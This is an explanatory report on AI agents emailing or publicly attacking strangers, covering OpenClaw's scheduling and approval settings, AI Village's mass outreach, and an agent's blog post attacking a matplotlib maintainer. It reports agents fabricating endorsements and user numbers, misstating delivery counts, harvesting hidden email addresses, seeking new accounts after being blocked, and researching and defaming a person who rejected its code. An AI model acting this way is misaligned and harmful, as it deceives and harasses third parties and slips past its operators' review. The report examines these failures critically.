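# AI agents that email or publicly attack strangers, and who answers for it

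## How an AI agent comes to contact a stranger

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, an email account and a command line, so it acts without a person approving each step. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent up, gives it accounts and goals, and can switch it off. Since late 2025, agents have sent unsolicited emails to strangers. Some of these emails came from AI Village, a public project that publishes its logs. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code.

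A chatbot can write the same email or post, but the person who asked for it reads the draft, perhaps changes it, and sends it under their own name. A recipient who objects is then dealing with someone who chose to send it. An agent can send the message itself. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents in a laboratory for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. They placed the agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, which means the agents could send email or run commands by themselves but did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and pass it to a person.

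### The parts of an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw is free software that runs a persistent agent on the operator's own machine. It is a convenient example because its documentation and default files are public. It began in November 2025 as a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) used the code history to show that its description changed to "personal AI assistant" in December, and that it was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it was renamed OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. About two weeks later, Shambaugh estimated that it had spread to hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

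OpenClaw's gateway, a program that runs on the operator's machine, connects a language model to chat apps, files, tools and a scheduler. OpenClaw has no model of its own, so the operator chooses one. It may be a commercial model, such as Anthropic's Claude, which the gateway calls over the internet, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and, with strong enough hardware, run locally.

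On each turn, the gateway sends the model a bundle of text containing instructions, memory and the latest message. The model returns text, which can include a request to use a tool, such as running a mail program with a given address and body. The gateway runs the tool, adds the result to the bundle and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns text with no tool request. Sending an email to a stranger can take a single pass through this loop.

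Several plain-text files on the operator's machine shape what the model returns. When the operator first starts OpenClaw, they give the agent a name and personality in a short dialogue, and the answers go into files that the gateway includes in every turn. SOUL.md holds the personality. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes lines such as "Have opinions" and "Be resourceful before asking". It ends by inviting the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, and it also instructs the agent to tell the user about any such change. OpenClaw's official personality guide includes a prompt for operators who want a sharper personality. The operator pastes it into the chat, and the model rewrites SOUL.md with strong opinions and without any rule that sounds corporate.

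A model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the agent writes daily notes and a longer-term file, MEMORY.md, and reads them back later. Shapira and colleagues note that the agent can modify these files and its own operating instructions, which makes it harder to establish later who wrote what. Shambaugh could not tell whether the operator had given MJ Rathbun its interest in open-source software or the agent had written that into its own SOUL.md.

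An outsider can also lead an agent to contact a stranger. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, warns that an agent may store instructions hidden in emails or web pages in its memory and act on them in a later session.

Scheduled tasks are what allow an agent to act when nobody is talking to it. In the versions of early 2026 there were two kinds:

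- A heartbeat was a periodic check-in, every 30 minutes by default according to OpenClaw, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. The gateway prompted the model to work through a checklist file, and the model could respond by answering an email or running a script. If nothing needed attention, the operator saw no message.
- A cron job (the name comes from the Unix scheduler) runs at a set time or interval. According to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, such a job can run in a fresh session with no earlier conversation in view, and the operator can set it to deliver no summary to anyone. The agent can also create jobs itself through a tool call.

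OpenClaw's developers have since merged heartbeat checks with ordinary scheduled jobs, and OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains how to convert the checks. *Automations* also describes triggers from outside, such as a new message in a Gmail inbox. *Standing orders* explains how an operator can give an agent "permanent operating authority" over a programme of work. The operator writes down the programme's triggers and limits, and the agent carries it out without a prompt for each task.

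Shapira and colleagues found that their agents very rarely used these mechanisms to pursue a goal unprompted. The agents mostly asked their operators for detailed instructions, even after being explicitly told to act autonomously, and humans initiated most of what they did. Part of the reason may have been technical, since scheduled tasks often failed to run before an upgrade on 10 February 2026. But even after the upgrade, the researchers saw no such independent behaviour unless an operator had given explicit instructions for it. Six agents in one laboratory are a small sample, but the finding is a reason to doubt that an agent left entirely to itself will start writing to strangers, and to look for the instruction behind any such contact.

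The agent needs accounts to contact outsiders. It can use its operator's accounts or have its own email address and GitHub account. The agents in the same study needed significant human help to open ProtonMail addresses, although one set up an email service by itself over several hours. Once connected, the agents answered routine mail on their own and referred suspicious messages to their operators.

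An agent can also reach strangers through GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Anyone with an account can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, reviews the request and accepts or closes it. Shambaugh does this for matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Its maintainers require a human who understands the change to vouch for any new code.

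### Where a person could read the message first

The operator can first review an agent's messages when writing its instructions, but no message exists yet, so the operator can only approve a type of message. A rule in the instruction files can then require the agent to ask before it sends anything. OpenClaw has loosened the wording of its default rule. An earlier version put emails, tweets, public posts and "anything that leaves the machine" under "Ask first". OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* now allows the agent to freely send messages, emails and posts that the user asked for, and requires it to ask only before public or outbound actions that the user did not request.

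That is a sensible rule for "email my landlord that I'll be late". It is much less clear when the operator has asked the agent to promote a project or get code accepted, because that request arguably covers every email or post that serves the goal, including ones the operator would have stopped if they had seen them. The same template lets the agent "commit and push" its own changes without asking, which means uploading files to a shared code store. If that store is public or feeds a website, pushing the changes also publishes them.

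A written rule also works only if the model follows it. IMDA warns in its guidance that such instructions can be bypassed or "forgotten", and recommends using a control in the system itself to require human approval of external communications.

OpenClaw has one such control, for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer, which is how an agent might run a mail program). OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes five modes:

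| Mode | What happens when the agent tries to run a command |
|---|---|
| deny | The gateway blocks it |
| allowlist | It runs only if the operator has listed it |
| ask | It runs if listed; otherwise a person must approve it |
| auto | It runs if listed; otherwise a reviewing step allows it, refuses it or asks a person |
| full | It runs without the ordinary prompts |

By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the operator's own machine without asking for approval, according to the documentation shipped with its May 2026 version, where the setting is named "YOLO mode". That version came out three months after the attack on Shambaugh, so this is weak evidence of how that agent was set up. But an operator of a recent version has no approval step to remove unless they added one.

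An operator who has added an approval requirement can remove it with a single command, `openclaw exec-policy preset yolo`. They can also weaken it by accident. If the list of permitted commands includes the mail program and sets no limit on its arguments, the agent can send any later email without approval, whatever the address or text. By default, a command that needs approval is blocked when nobody is there to answer, so an operator who wants the agent to send mail overnight has some reason to loosen the requirement.

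The control also covers only commands. A separate setting determines whether the agent has a messaging tool, so the agent can send messages that the control does not cover. An operator who wants to be sure can withhold the sending account, or route outbound traffic through a separate program that the agent cannot change, as IMDA recommends.

After an agent sends a message, its operator can still read the logs and stop the next message, if the logs exist. IMDA points out that, by default, OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer empties at every restart.

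### Who can see the message, and who can stop it

Besides the operator, an incident can involve the maker of the agent software and a model provider, the company whose language model the agent calls. It usually also involves a platform, a service such as Gmail, GitHub or Wikipedia where the agent acts or publishes. A principal is anyone whose instructions the agent is meant to follow, normally the operator or a user the operator has given access. A third party is a person the agent affects who is not its principal and has no contract or other dealings with its operator. Shapira and colleagues use the wider term "non-owner" for anyone who interacts with an agent without administrative control over it, so their non-owners include colleagues in a shared chat as well as strangers.

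| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Instructions, memory, sent messages, and logs if kept | Everything: it can require approval, withdraw accounts or switch the agent off |
| Model provider | The text that the gateway sends to its model | Further use of its model, by closing the customer's account |
| Maker of the agent software | Ordinarily nothing about a particular agent run on someone's own machine | Little directly; it can change the defaults in later versions |
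| Platform | The agent's account and what passes through it | The account, the post or the message |
| Third party | The message or post it receives or finds | Its own inbox; a maintainer can also close a pull request |

Shambaugh wrote that no central actor can shut these agents down. That is true of the software as a whole, because copies run on other people's computers, but for a single agent it depends on where the model runs. IMDA notes that an agent relying on an outside model may send the model's provider the operator's messages, emails and files as context, often without the operator thinking about it. A commercial provider may therefore hold the draft of an offending message and be able to cut off the customer behind it. If the model runs on the operator's own hardware, no provider is involved. A stranger cannot tell from the message which is the case, and Shambaugh had to ask publicly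 which model had produced the post about him.

### Why a stranger is worse placed than a customer

A customer who has trouble with an AI product has accepted terms of service that set out at least some of each side's obligations. The customer also has an account the company can look up, a support address, and perhaps a payment to dispute. The recipient of an agent's email has none of these. The operator may well have broken the model provider's terms or the platform's rules, but the recipient is not a party to either agreement and learns of a breach only if someone tells them.

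People contacted by an agent often don't know who deployed it. According to Shambaugh, nobody has to register to run OpenClaw on their own machine, and joining Moltbook, a social network for agents, required only an unverified X account. He ended his account of the agent's attack on him by asking whoever had deployed it to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. He could close the pull request and respond publicly, but he couldn't correct the agent's instructions or switch it off.

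Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees*, a legal commentary, compares such an agent to a trustee, who holds standing authority and can be accountable to people who never authorised the relationship. The comparison fits the agent's standing authority well but its contact with strangers less well, because a trustee owes loyalty to beneficiaries, and the recipient of an unwanted email is not obviously a beneficiary.

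Any such case therefore raises three factual questions before the legal ones. The first is whether a person directed the act, either by ordering it or by writing instructions that made it likely. The second is whether the person emailed or attacked could find the operator, or get someone else to. The third is who, if anyone, put the matter right by taking down the post, stopping the emails or apologising.

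## Emails to strangers: a case with published logs

Outsiders usually find it hard to tell whether a person directed an agent's act. AI Village is an exception, because its operator, Sage, publishes the agents' messages, actions and notes. Sage is an American nonprofit that Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, described as loosely affiliated with the effective altruism movement. It has run the project through its website, AI Digest, since April 2025, starting with four agents and reaching ten by that December.

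Each agent is a different model, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or another company. It has its own Linux computer, a GitHub account and a Google Workspace account that includes Gmail. Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, explains in *How the AI Village works* (2026) that the models work from screenshots and respond by clicking or typing. Most of the agents therefore send email by clicking through the ordinary Gmail page. About every 40 actions, an agent writes notes on what it will need later and starts afresh with those notes. A false statement in them can affect the agent's writing for weeks.

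Staff set a goal, usually on a Monday, with one message in the group chat, and typically send one to four more over the week. Viewers could also post in the chat at first, but Sage closed it to them during 2025 to see what the agents would do alone. Binksmith says the agents have "probably" come up with their own strategies since then, but he isn't certain because strangers can still email them suggestions.

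For the first few months, the agents were too clumsy to bother many people. AI Digest reports that during the spring 2025 fundraiser, OpenAI's o1 failed to send most of its emails, and other agents had the same trouble.

### The autumn 2025 outreach

On 20 October 2025, Binksmith gave the agents the goal "Reduce global poverty as much as you can". AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) summarises what followed, with dates. The agents built a web page that checks which benefits a person qualifies for, and planned to promote it on Reddit, but Reddit blocked their network. One agent tried to register a throwaway account and was blocked in the same way. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called for the agents to email charities instead, and by the end of the day they had contacted more than 50 organisations. The next day they sent follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines.

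The agents' goal for the first half of November was to create a popular daily puzzle game. They copied the format of Connections, a New York Times word game, and spent much of the first week getting their version online. They began mass emailing only after someone, presumably on the staff, advised them to stop waiting and make the game popular. According to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, they sent 120 to 150 emails. Some went to games journalists, and others to schools and the wellness programmes of healthcare organisations.

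Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the agents, wrote both of these summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain inaccuracies. Shoshannah Tekofsky examined the emails themselves in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, which the project published on 21 November 2025. In two weeks, four Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

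The version of the article that Willison quoted on 26 December said that the agents had sent about 300 emails and that the invented addresses "luckily" offered some protection. The current version says that they "attempted to send" the emails, that a few dozen got through, and that the agents now have instructions not to send unsolicited email. The correction greatly lowers the number of people affected, but it changes little about what to expect of the agents, because they tried to send all 300 and missed most of their targets through incompetence.

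Even the corrected figures are rough. Tekofsky gives no method for the count, and the tallies in the two summaries come to roughly 200 emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported that all 60 of its healthcare emails had been delivered, which alone is more than a few dozen. But its evidence was that no bounce message had come back. Some mail servers accept a message to a nonexistent address and silently discard it, so the organisers' lower figure may be right.

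### How a rejection became an endorsement

Heifer International, an American anti-poverty organisation, was the only charity to give the agents a real answer. It replied separately to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, through two representatives, and declined both times. Opus 4.1 understood its reply correctly. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had "read and reviewed our tool". It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and that they could use this as "social proof". According to Tekofsky, Heifer had said only that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex.

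The claim grew over dozens of emails to other organisations:

| Agent | What it claimed about Heifer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | It found the tool "valuable"; it had tested the loading speed (o3, another agent, had done that); its Senior Director had tested the tool |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | It had fully adopted the tool, and one or two other charities were joining |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | It had highlighted the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes |
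| Claude Opus 4.1 | It had validated the tool and was deploying it globally |

Opus 4.1's notes contained both its own record of the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof, and every prompt it received included those notes. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agent's reasoning and thought "doublethink" was the most obvious explanation. A simpler possibility is that a model asked to write a persuasive email just uses the more persuasive of two conflicting notes.

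Part of the error also got into the project's own history. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that first misread the reply, wrote in the public October summary that Heifer had at least reviewed the tool. It also mentioned only one refusal, though Tekofsky had found two.

The November emails were no more accurate, although the agents had no rejection to misread. Sonnet 4.5 told the host of a games channel that it had followed the channel "for years". Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations had deployed the puzzle nationwide, and Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers were using it in class. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials and user numbers. At the end of the two weeks, the agents' own analytics showed about 25 visitors.

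Among the other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails each, and o3 sent none. GPT-5 repeated the Heifer claim and invented endorsements, while Tekofsky judged Gemini's emails truthful and named it the most honest agent so far. Seven emails is a small basis for that judgment. In November, most of the Claude agents wrote accurate emails at first and inaccurate ones after about five to ten, so Gemini may have sent too few to show the same change. It had also been locked out of its email account for much of the October campaign. The comparison is stronger evidence that the Claude agents sent far more email than that they were less honest per email.

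### Christmas Day 2025

On 22 December, Binksmith gave the ten agents a new goal for the week. They were to do "as many (and as wonderful!)" random acts of kindness as they could, for a variety of people. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the person appreciated it. His message did not mention email or programmers.

The agents chose to send thank-you emails. *Do random acts of kindness!* (AI Digest, 2025), another summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 sent eleven on the first day and Haiku 4.5 sent 24. The agents followed a checking routine they called "Law M". After clicking Send, an agent looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then checked that the count in its Sent folder had gone up by one. This proved that the email had gone out, but Binksmith had asked them to prove something else. By Christmas Day they had recorded 157 acts and one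 confirmed warm reply, from a woman who runs a chair-caning business. Almost none of the 157 acts counted under the terms of the goal. The summary's opening line describes "hundreds" of emails, which is more than its own running total supports.

The agents had also become better at finding people's email addresses. GitHub lets programmers hide their email address on their profile, but each commit (a recorded change to the code) usually carries its author's address. Adding ".patch" to the commit's web address displays it. Opus 4.5 found this trick on 24 December. The trick removed an accidental protection, since most of the emails in the autumn had gone to addresses that did not exist. Anti-spam and data-protection law may apply to collecting addresses this way.

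Willison reconstructed what happened next by saving all the data that the project's replay page loads in a browser, then using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to pull out every entry about Rob Pike. Pike co-created the programming language Go and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the web.

| Time on 25 December (UTC) | What Opus 4.5 reported |
|---|---|
| 18:37:38 | It had found Pike's address in a commit to Go and typed it into the "To" field |
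| 18:39:29 | It had typed the subject line |
| 18:42:26 | It had typed six paragraphs of thanks but had not clicked Send |
| 18:43:34 | It had sent the email, and its Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59 |

The four entries span just under six minutes, much of which the agent spent restarting sessions and checking what it had typed. It had searched for Pike's address before the first entry. It had sent its previous email, to Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, at 18:28, so finding Pike's address and writing to him took at most about 15 minutes. The agent had started that morning with Anders Hejlsberg, a programmer at Microsoft. After Pike, it listed among its next candidates Brendan Eich and Linus Torvalds, both of whom Haiku 4.5 had already emailed the day before.

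The email thanked Pike for Go, UTF-8 and other work, and for showing that good solutions often come from removing complexity. It was signed "Claude Opus 4.5, AI Village", with the project's web address and a notice at the bottom that he was dealing with an AI system whose conversations are public by default. So Pike could find the operator from the email, which Shambaugh could not do when an agent attacked him the following February. The signature still misled some people. Willison saw comments from readers outraged at Anthropic, which had supplied the model but had nothing to do with the experiment.

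Pike posted a screenshot of the email on the social network Bluesky with a furious, obscene message. He attacked the money and equipment that go into AI and the damage he thinks it does to society. He was particularly angry that its makers would "have your vile machines thank me for striving for simpler software". Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) is sympathetic to him, but points out that he designed an early text generator in the 1980s, whose posts to an online discussion group fooled many readers. However, that program posted to a group and did not look up anyone's private address.

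Two other recipients replied to complain. Van Rossum wrote "Stop." Dan Abramov, a well-known web developer, asked the agent to tell the whole Village that spamming people is not a kindness, and to confirm that it had told them.

The agents probably read these complaints later than the summary indicates. The summary dates the discovery to 18:10 UTC on Christmas Day, 18 minutes before Opus 4.5 emailed van Rossum, according to the agent's own record. But it also quotes an agent's comment that the complaints validated "Adam's new policy", which Binksmith formally announced on the 26th, by the summary's own dates. The summary's order of events, in which the agents receive complaints and then change course, may therefore make them look more responsive than they were. When Binksmith explained the change, he mentioned Pike and the wider public reaction.

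### What the logs can and cannot settle

The logs are about as good as evidence gets on who directed the act. They contain the full goal and a timed record of the steps from there to Pike's inbox, and Pike's screenshot independently confirms that the email arrived. A person told the agents to perform as many acts of kindness as possible towards people outside the project, and had given them email accounts. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (February 2026), says that both the spam and the false charity claims happened without human prompting, which is true if it means that nobody told the agents to email strangers. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely pursued a goal unprompted, and AI Village is consistent with that finding because its agents had an instruction broad enough to cover writing to almost anyone.

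The logs are weaker evidence of why an agent wrote something false. After the autumn emails, the team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so, for instance by reporting a web address that did not exist. The count includes only stated intentions, and a model can make a false claim without stating an intention to do so, as happened in the Heifer emails. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented user numbers for the puzzle game, its recorded reasoning contained only a note that growth figures would "demonstrate relevance".

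Much of an agent's log is also its own account of what it did. An entry such as "60/60 delivered" shows only that the agent wrote those words, and somebody still has to check them against the mail server. Claude Sonnet 4.5's summaries can introduce further mistakes, as with Heifer's supposed review and the time of van Rossum's complaint. Willison avoided relying on the summaries by reading the underlying entries, which took some technical skill.

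If a recipient deleted the email without answering, the logs show only that no reply came. They also can't show how often other agents would send such emails, because each model has only one long-running copy in the Village, with its own accumulated notes, and the agents influence one another. Tekofsky calls the events "existence proofs", meaning that they show what agents can do but not how likely they are to do it.

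### Willison's objection and Binksmith's reply

Willison thought Tekofsky's November article had missed the point by focusing on the falsehoods. He wrote that agents will obviously make mistakes. He objected to Sage letting them send unsolicited email to real people "without any human review". In his view, a human should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time. That objection applies even to accurate emails, and the one to Pike does seem to have been accurate.

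Binksmith replied on Twitter that the agents have email because the project studies how well they handle real tasks, such as running a merchandise shop or organising an event, which require contact with the outside world. He said they hadn't emailed many people until recently, so the team hadn't "really grappled" with the problem. He thought the emails had wasted a "pretty minimal" amount of time, but Pike had reacted strongly and other people had been more negative than the team would have predicted, so he had told the agents to stop. He conceded that he should probably have done so during the poverty goal. Hawking's Gizmodo article, *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, also quotes him as calling it "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

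The concession was warranted, because by Christmas the first mass emails were two months old and the project had published an article about them almost five weeks earlier. Binksmith's need for real-world tasks is a good reason to give agents an email account, but a weaker reason to let them send emails without review. A staff member could have read each draft and still learned what the agent would have sent. Waiting for approval would have made the agents less autonomous, though, and the project tries to avoid intervening.

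He is probably right that any one recipient loses little time, since a thank-you note takes a few seconds to delete. But every sender can make the same argument, and the recipient has to deal with all their emails. In the blog post *Laying it on thick*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) describes a sharp increase in promotional emails that an AI has apparently customised for each of hundreds of recipients. Sloan finds them worse than ordinary mass mailings because of the false familiarity. Those emails seem to come from people promoting their own projects, so the case is slightly different, but they arrive in the same inboxes. Willison's main complaint was that no person had decided to write to Pike, and that doesn't depend on how much time the email took.

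### The rule against unsolicited contact

On 26 December, Binksmith added a rule to the agents' prompt against emailing anyone who had not contacted them first, and repeated it in the chat. The agents began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead. Thirty-seven minutes after the email rule, going by the time the summary gives for it, he extended the rule to pull requests and comments on GitHub. The agents stopped, wrote a long guide to "consent-centric kindness", and built a form for people to request help. They asked Binksmith to approve the form but had no answer by the end of the day.

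Willison at first thought a prompt was a poor fix, since Sage could take away the agents' Google accounts instead. He changed his mind because the agents have unrestricted use of a computer. Without an instruction not to email people, an agent could open a browser and register for free webmail somewhere else. The October logs support his view, since an agent that could not post on Reddit tried to open a new account there within a day. Reddit's network block defeated every attempt, so a block like this can stop an agent. Sage could have combined the instruction with a block on outgoing mail, as IMDA recommends for OpenClaw, but an agent with a browser can reach strangers through so many websites that Sage would have had to block much of the internet.

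Evidence on whether the agents followed the rule through 2026 is patchy and comes almost entirely from the project itself. In late January, the agents had a personality quiz to promote and no access to social media. According to AI Digest's *Create and promote a “Which AI Village Agent Are You?” personality quiz!*, they promoted it through GitHub Issues, the public threads in which people report problems with a project. This kept to the December rule if they opened the threads in their own projects, but opening them in strangers' projects would have been much the same as what Binksmith had told them to stop.

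The spring fundraiser is similarly hard to classify. In April, the agent Claude Sonnet 4.6 posted an appeal for Doctors Without Borders on the Effective Altruism Forum, and named itself and its operator in the first sentence. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, and that Gemini 3.1 tried to post on Hacker News and LessWrong, two discussion sites for people. A post on a public forum is less intrusive than an email to a private address, but its readers hadn't asked for it either.

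By June 2026, Sage had a more detailed rule. Before an agent contacts a real person or posts on a website meant for people, it must submit the recipient and the text to staff through a tool called "request outreach approval". Staff approve only messages that should provide "substantial value" to the recipient. Agents may still reply to anyone who writes to them first, and may contact other AI agents, without approval. Binksmith says he introduced the system because agents often overestimated how much people would value hearing from them, or did not consider it at all.

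This is very close to the human review that Willison asked for, but it still relies on the agent to submit the request. If staff refuse, a prompt tells the agent not to go ahead, but Binksmith describes nothing that would stop it from sending the message through Gmail anyway. The staff also have more agents to supervise. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, published after OpenAI's 26 August 2026 report on that incident, reports 27 agents in the main Village and 11 in a second one open to humans.

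Nobody outside Sage seems to have checked how often the agents follow the rule. Researchers could check, because Sage has released more than a year of transcripts to them. AI Digest offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying the transcripts.

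## The February 2026 attack on a software maintainer

About seven weeks after Claude Opus 4.5 thanked Rob Pike by email, the OpenClaw agent MJ Rathbun published its post attacking Scott Shambaugh. Willison (2026) thought this was significantly worse than AI Village's December emails, because MJ Rathbun attacked someone's reputation to get its code accepted.

The agent used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. A reader of Shambaugh's blog traced its profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist born in 1860 who specialised in crustaceans.

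On 10 February 2026, the agent opened pull request 31132 to matplotlib. It proposed replacing `column_stack`, a function in NumPy (a Python library for arrays of numbers), with the faster `vstack().T`. `column_stack` joins arrays side by side and interleaves their values in memory, while `vstack().T` copies each array in one block and then treats the rows as columns. The two give the same result only if the arrays have matching dimensions.

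The agent's first attempt ignored that condition. According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog, a script replaced all 52 uses of `column_stack` across 20 files, and the project's automated tests failed almost immediately. The agent then reduced the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. It planned to wait for a review and look for more tasks labeled "good first issue".

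Shambaugh closed the pull request about 40 minutes after it opened, according to *When AI Fights Back* by the developer Umesh Malik. Shambaugh wrote that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that "this issue is intended for human contributors". About five hours later, at 05:23 UTC on 11 February, the agent replied with a comment that linked to a new blog post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and ended with "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

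Malik's times put the closing shortly after midnight UTC, when it was still 10 February in the United States. That would explain why *WTF*, Mossdorf's article for the German news site heise, dates it to the 11th. In a second post on 11 February, *Two Hours of War*, the agent (Rathbun, 2026) gave a shorter timescale, putting everything from the pull request to the "full-on public battle" within two hours.

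Later that day, the agent published an apology, "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", in which it admitted that it had "crossed a line". The blogger DeepakNess quotes its promise to "do better about reading project policies before contributing". By 12 February, the pull request had 45 comments, some of them attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions, and a maintainer locked the thread to outsiders. The agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it. If its website is accurate, the agent had published the attack within four days of being switched on, as the Python developer Seth Larson (2026) pointed out in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*.

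### The contents of the attack post

The agent recorded how it prepared the attack in *Two Hours of War*. Under the heading "Counterattack", it listed writing a "scathing" post and making it "a permanent public record". Below the note "Research the target", it printed the commands it had used to look up Shambaugh's GitHub profile and search for his contributions to matplotlib. The search found at least seven accepted pull requests in which he had improved the library's performance. According to Shambaugh, the agent also searched the wider internet for his personal information and used it to argue that he was "better than this".

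The agent used Shambaugh's record to accuse him of hypocrisy. It wrote that Matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him but refused a 36% speed-up from the agent. The 36% came from a benchmark in which the running time per call fell from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Malik reproduces a second benchmark of the same change, in which NumPy has to expand one array to fit another. There the gain was only 24%, less than Shambaugh's 25%.

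The speed-up was not the agent's idea either. In the second post of his series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had found the improvement himself, and had described the solution and run benchmarks when he wrote up the task. The agent was therefore comparing two of his ideas.

The agent invented Shambaugh's motives, with only his short closing comment to go on. It wrote that the pull request had "threatened" him and made him wonder "what's my value?", and that he had "lashed out" to protect "his little fiefdom". It introduced this passage as what "I think" happened, but a few lines later it dropped the hedge and wrote, "It's insecurity, plain and simple." Shambaugh says the post also presented hallucinated details as fact, though he doesn't list them.

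Other statements were true but misleading. The agent stressed that Shambaugh's reason for closing the pull request wasn't that it "broke anything". That was correct, since the revised version passed the tests, but the first version had failed them. In *Two Hours of War*, the agent described checking that the change was safe and didn't mention the failure.

The agent presented the episode as discrimination. It wrote of "prejudice", told readers not to "accept discrimination quietly", and planned to document future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights". Its argument was persuasive partly because one of its complaints was accurate. Shambaugh had closed the pull request without a technical review because an agent had submitted it. Many programmers believe code should be judged on its merits, so a reader who knew only why the request was closed could reasonably have sided with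 the agent.

The agent's plans included an appeal to matplotlib's other maintainers, but only as something to consider after the attack. Shambaugh wrote in his reply on the pull request that a contributor who disagrees with a decision should first leave a comment asking for an explanation.

### Why matplotlib turned the code down

The task was for beginners. Shambaugh says that describing and benchmarking the improvement took him longer than making the change would have. He left it undone so that someone new to the project could learn to contribute with little at stake and with help from the maintainers. It matters who does a task meant to teach a newcomer. This also answers the charge of hypocrisy, because Shambaugh had chosen not to make this speed-up himself.

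He argues that such teaching is wasted on "ephemeral" agents. That is slightly overstated, because an OpenClaw agent keeps notes between sessions, and MJ Rathbun published a list of what it had learned about NumPy from the failed tests. But the maintainers also wanted to bring people into the project's community, and notes in an agent's memory files don't do that.

Another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, gave a more general reason. He wrote in the thread that agents make code easy to produce, but a few core developers still have to review it by hand. An agent that submits many small changes can therefore take up more volunteer time than it saves, even if every change is correct. Matplotlib's rules also required a human to vouch for the code, and the agent's code had no one to do that.

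The speed-up also proved doubtful. Malik reports that Hoffmann found a clear advantage only for arrays of more than about 3,000 elements, and that another contributor found a different threshold on different machines. The maintainers decided that the gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth the effort. Shambaugh says they wouldn't have merged the code anyway.

A reader commented on Shambaugh's blog that a human beginner would then have wasted their time too, and that rejecting the code on technical grounds would have avoided the quarrel. Another reader replied that a beginner would at least have learned something from the feedback. The objection has some force against the choice of task, but less against Shambaugh's closing comment if, as he says, the maintainers reached their view of the speed-up in later discussion. Malik says instead that they had dropped the task before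 the agent submitted anything, which is hard to reconcile with Shambaugh telling the agent that the task was for humans.

Shambaugh replied mildly to the agent. He wrote that personal attacks like these would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how the situation developed. He added that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible for its conduct. He later said he had written the reply mostly for future agents that might read the page.

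### Effects on Shambaugh

The attack didn't get the code accepted, but Shambaugh still described it as an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". He meant that much other software depends on matplotlib, so anyone who can bully its maintainers can get code into all of it. Malik compares the incident to the backdoor in xz-utils, a widely used compression tool, where people pressured a maintainer to accept contributions that served a hidden purpose. The pressure on Shambaugh was similar in kind, but MJ Rathbun's nine replacements showed no sign of harmful code.

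Shambaugh also warned that agents might soon carry out blackmail. The attack is weaker evidence for that, because the agent published its accusations at once, without offering to withhold them in return for anything. But the attack does show that an agent can do the research a blackmailer would need.

The post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated, without counting, that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog instead of his own account of events or the full GitHub thread. Commenters may not be typical of readers. On the pull request itself, where people could read the whole exchange, his closing comment drew more than 100 thumbs-up reactions. Both observations suggest the post was most persuasive to people who had seen only the agent's side.

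He was more worried about software that might read the post later. A person who found it might ask him about it or look up the thread, but he wondered whether ChatGPT would report that he was a "prejudiced hypocrite" if an employer asked it to review his job application. He tried asking several chatbots to research the affair, and their safety filters often ended the conversation. One reader suggested that Anthropic's Claude may have stopped because people had covered the agent's GitHub pages with a test phrase that makes Claude refuse to continue. If so, the refusals are weak evidence of how hiring software would treat him.

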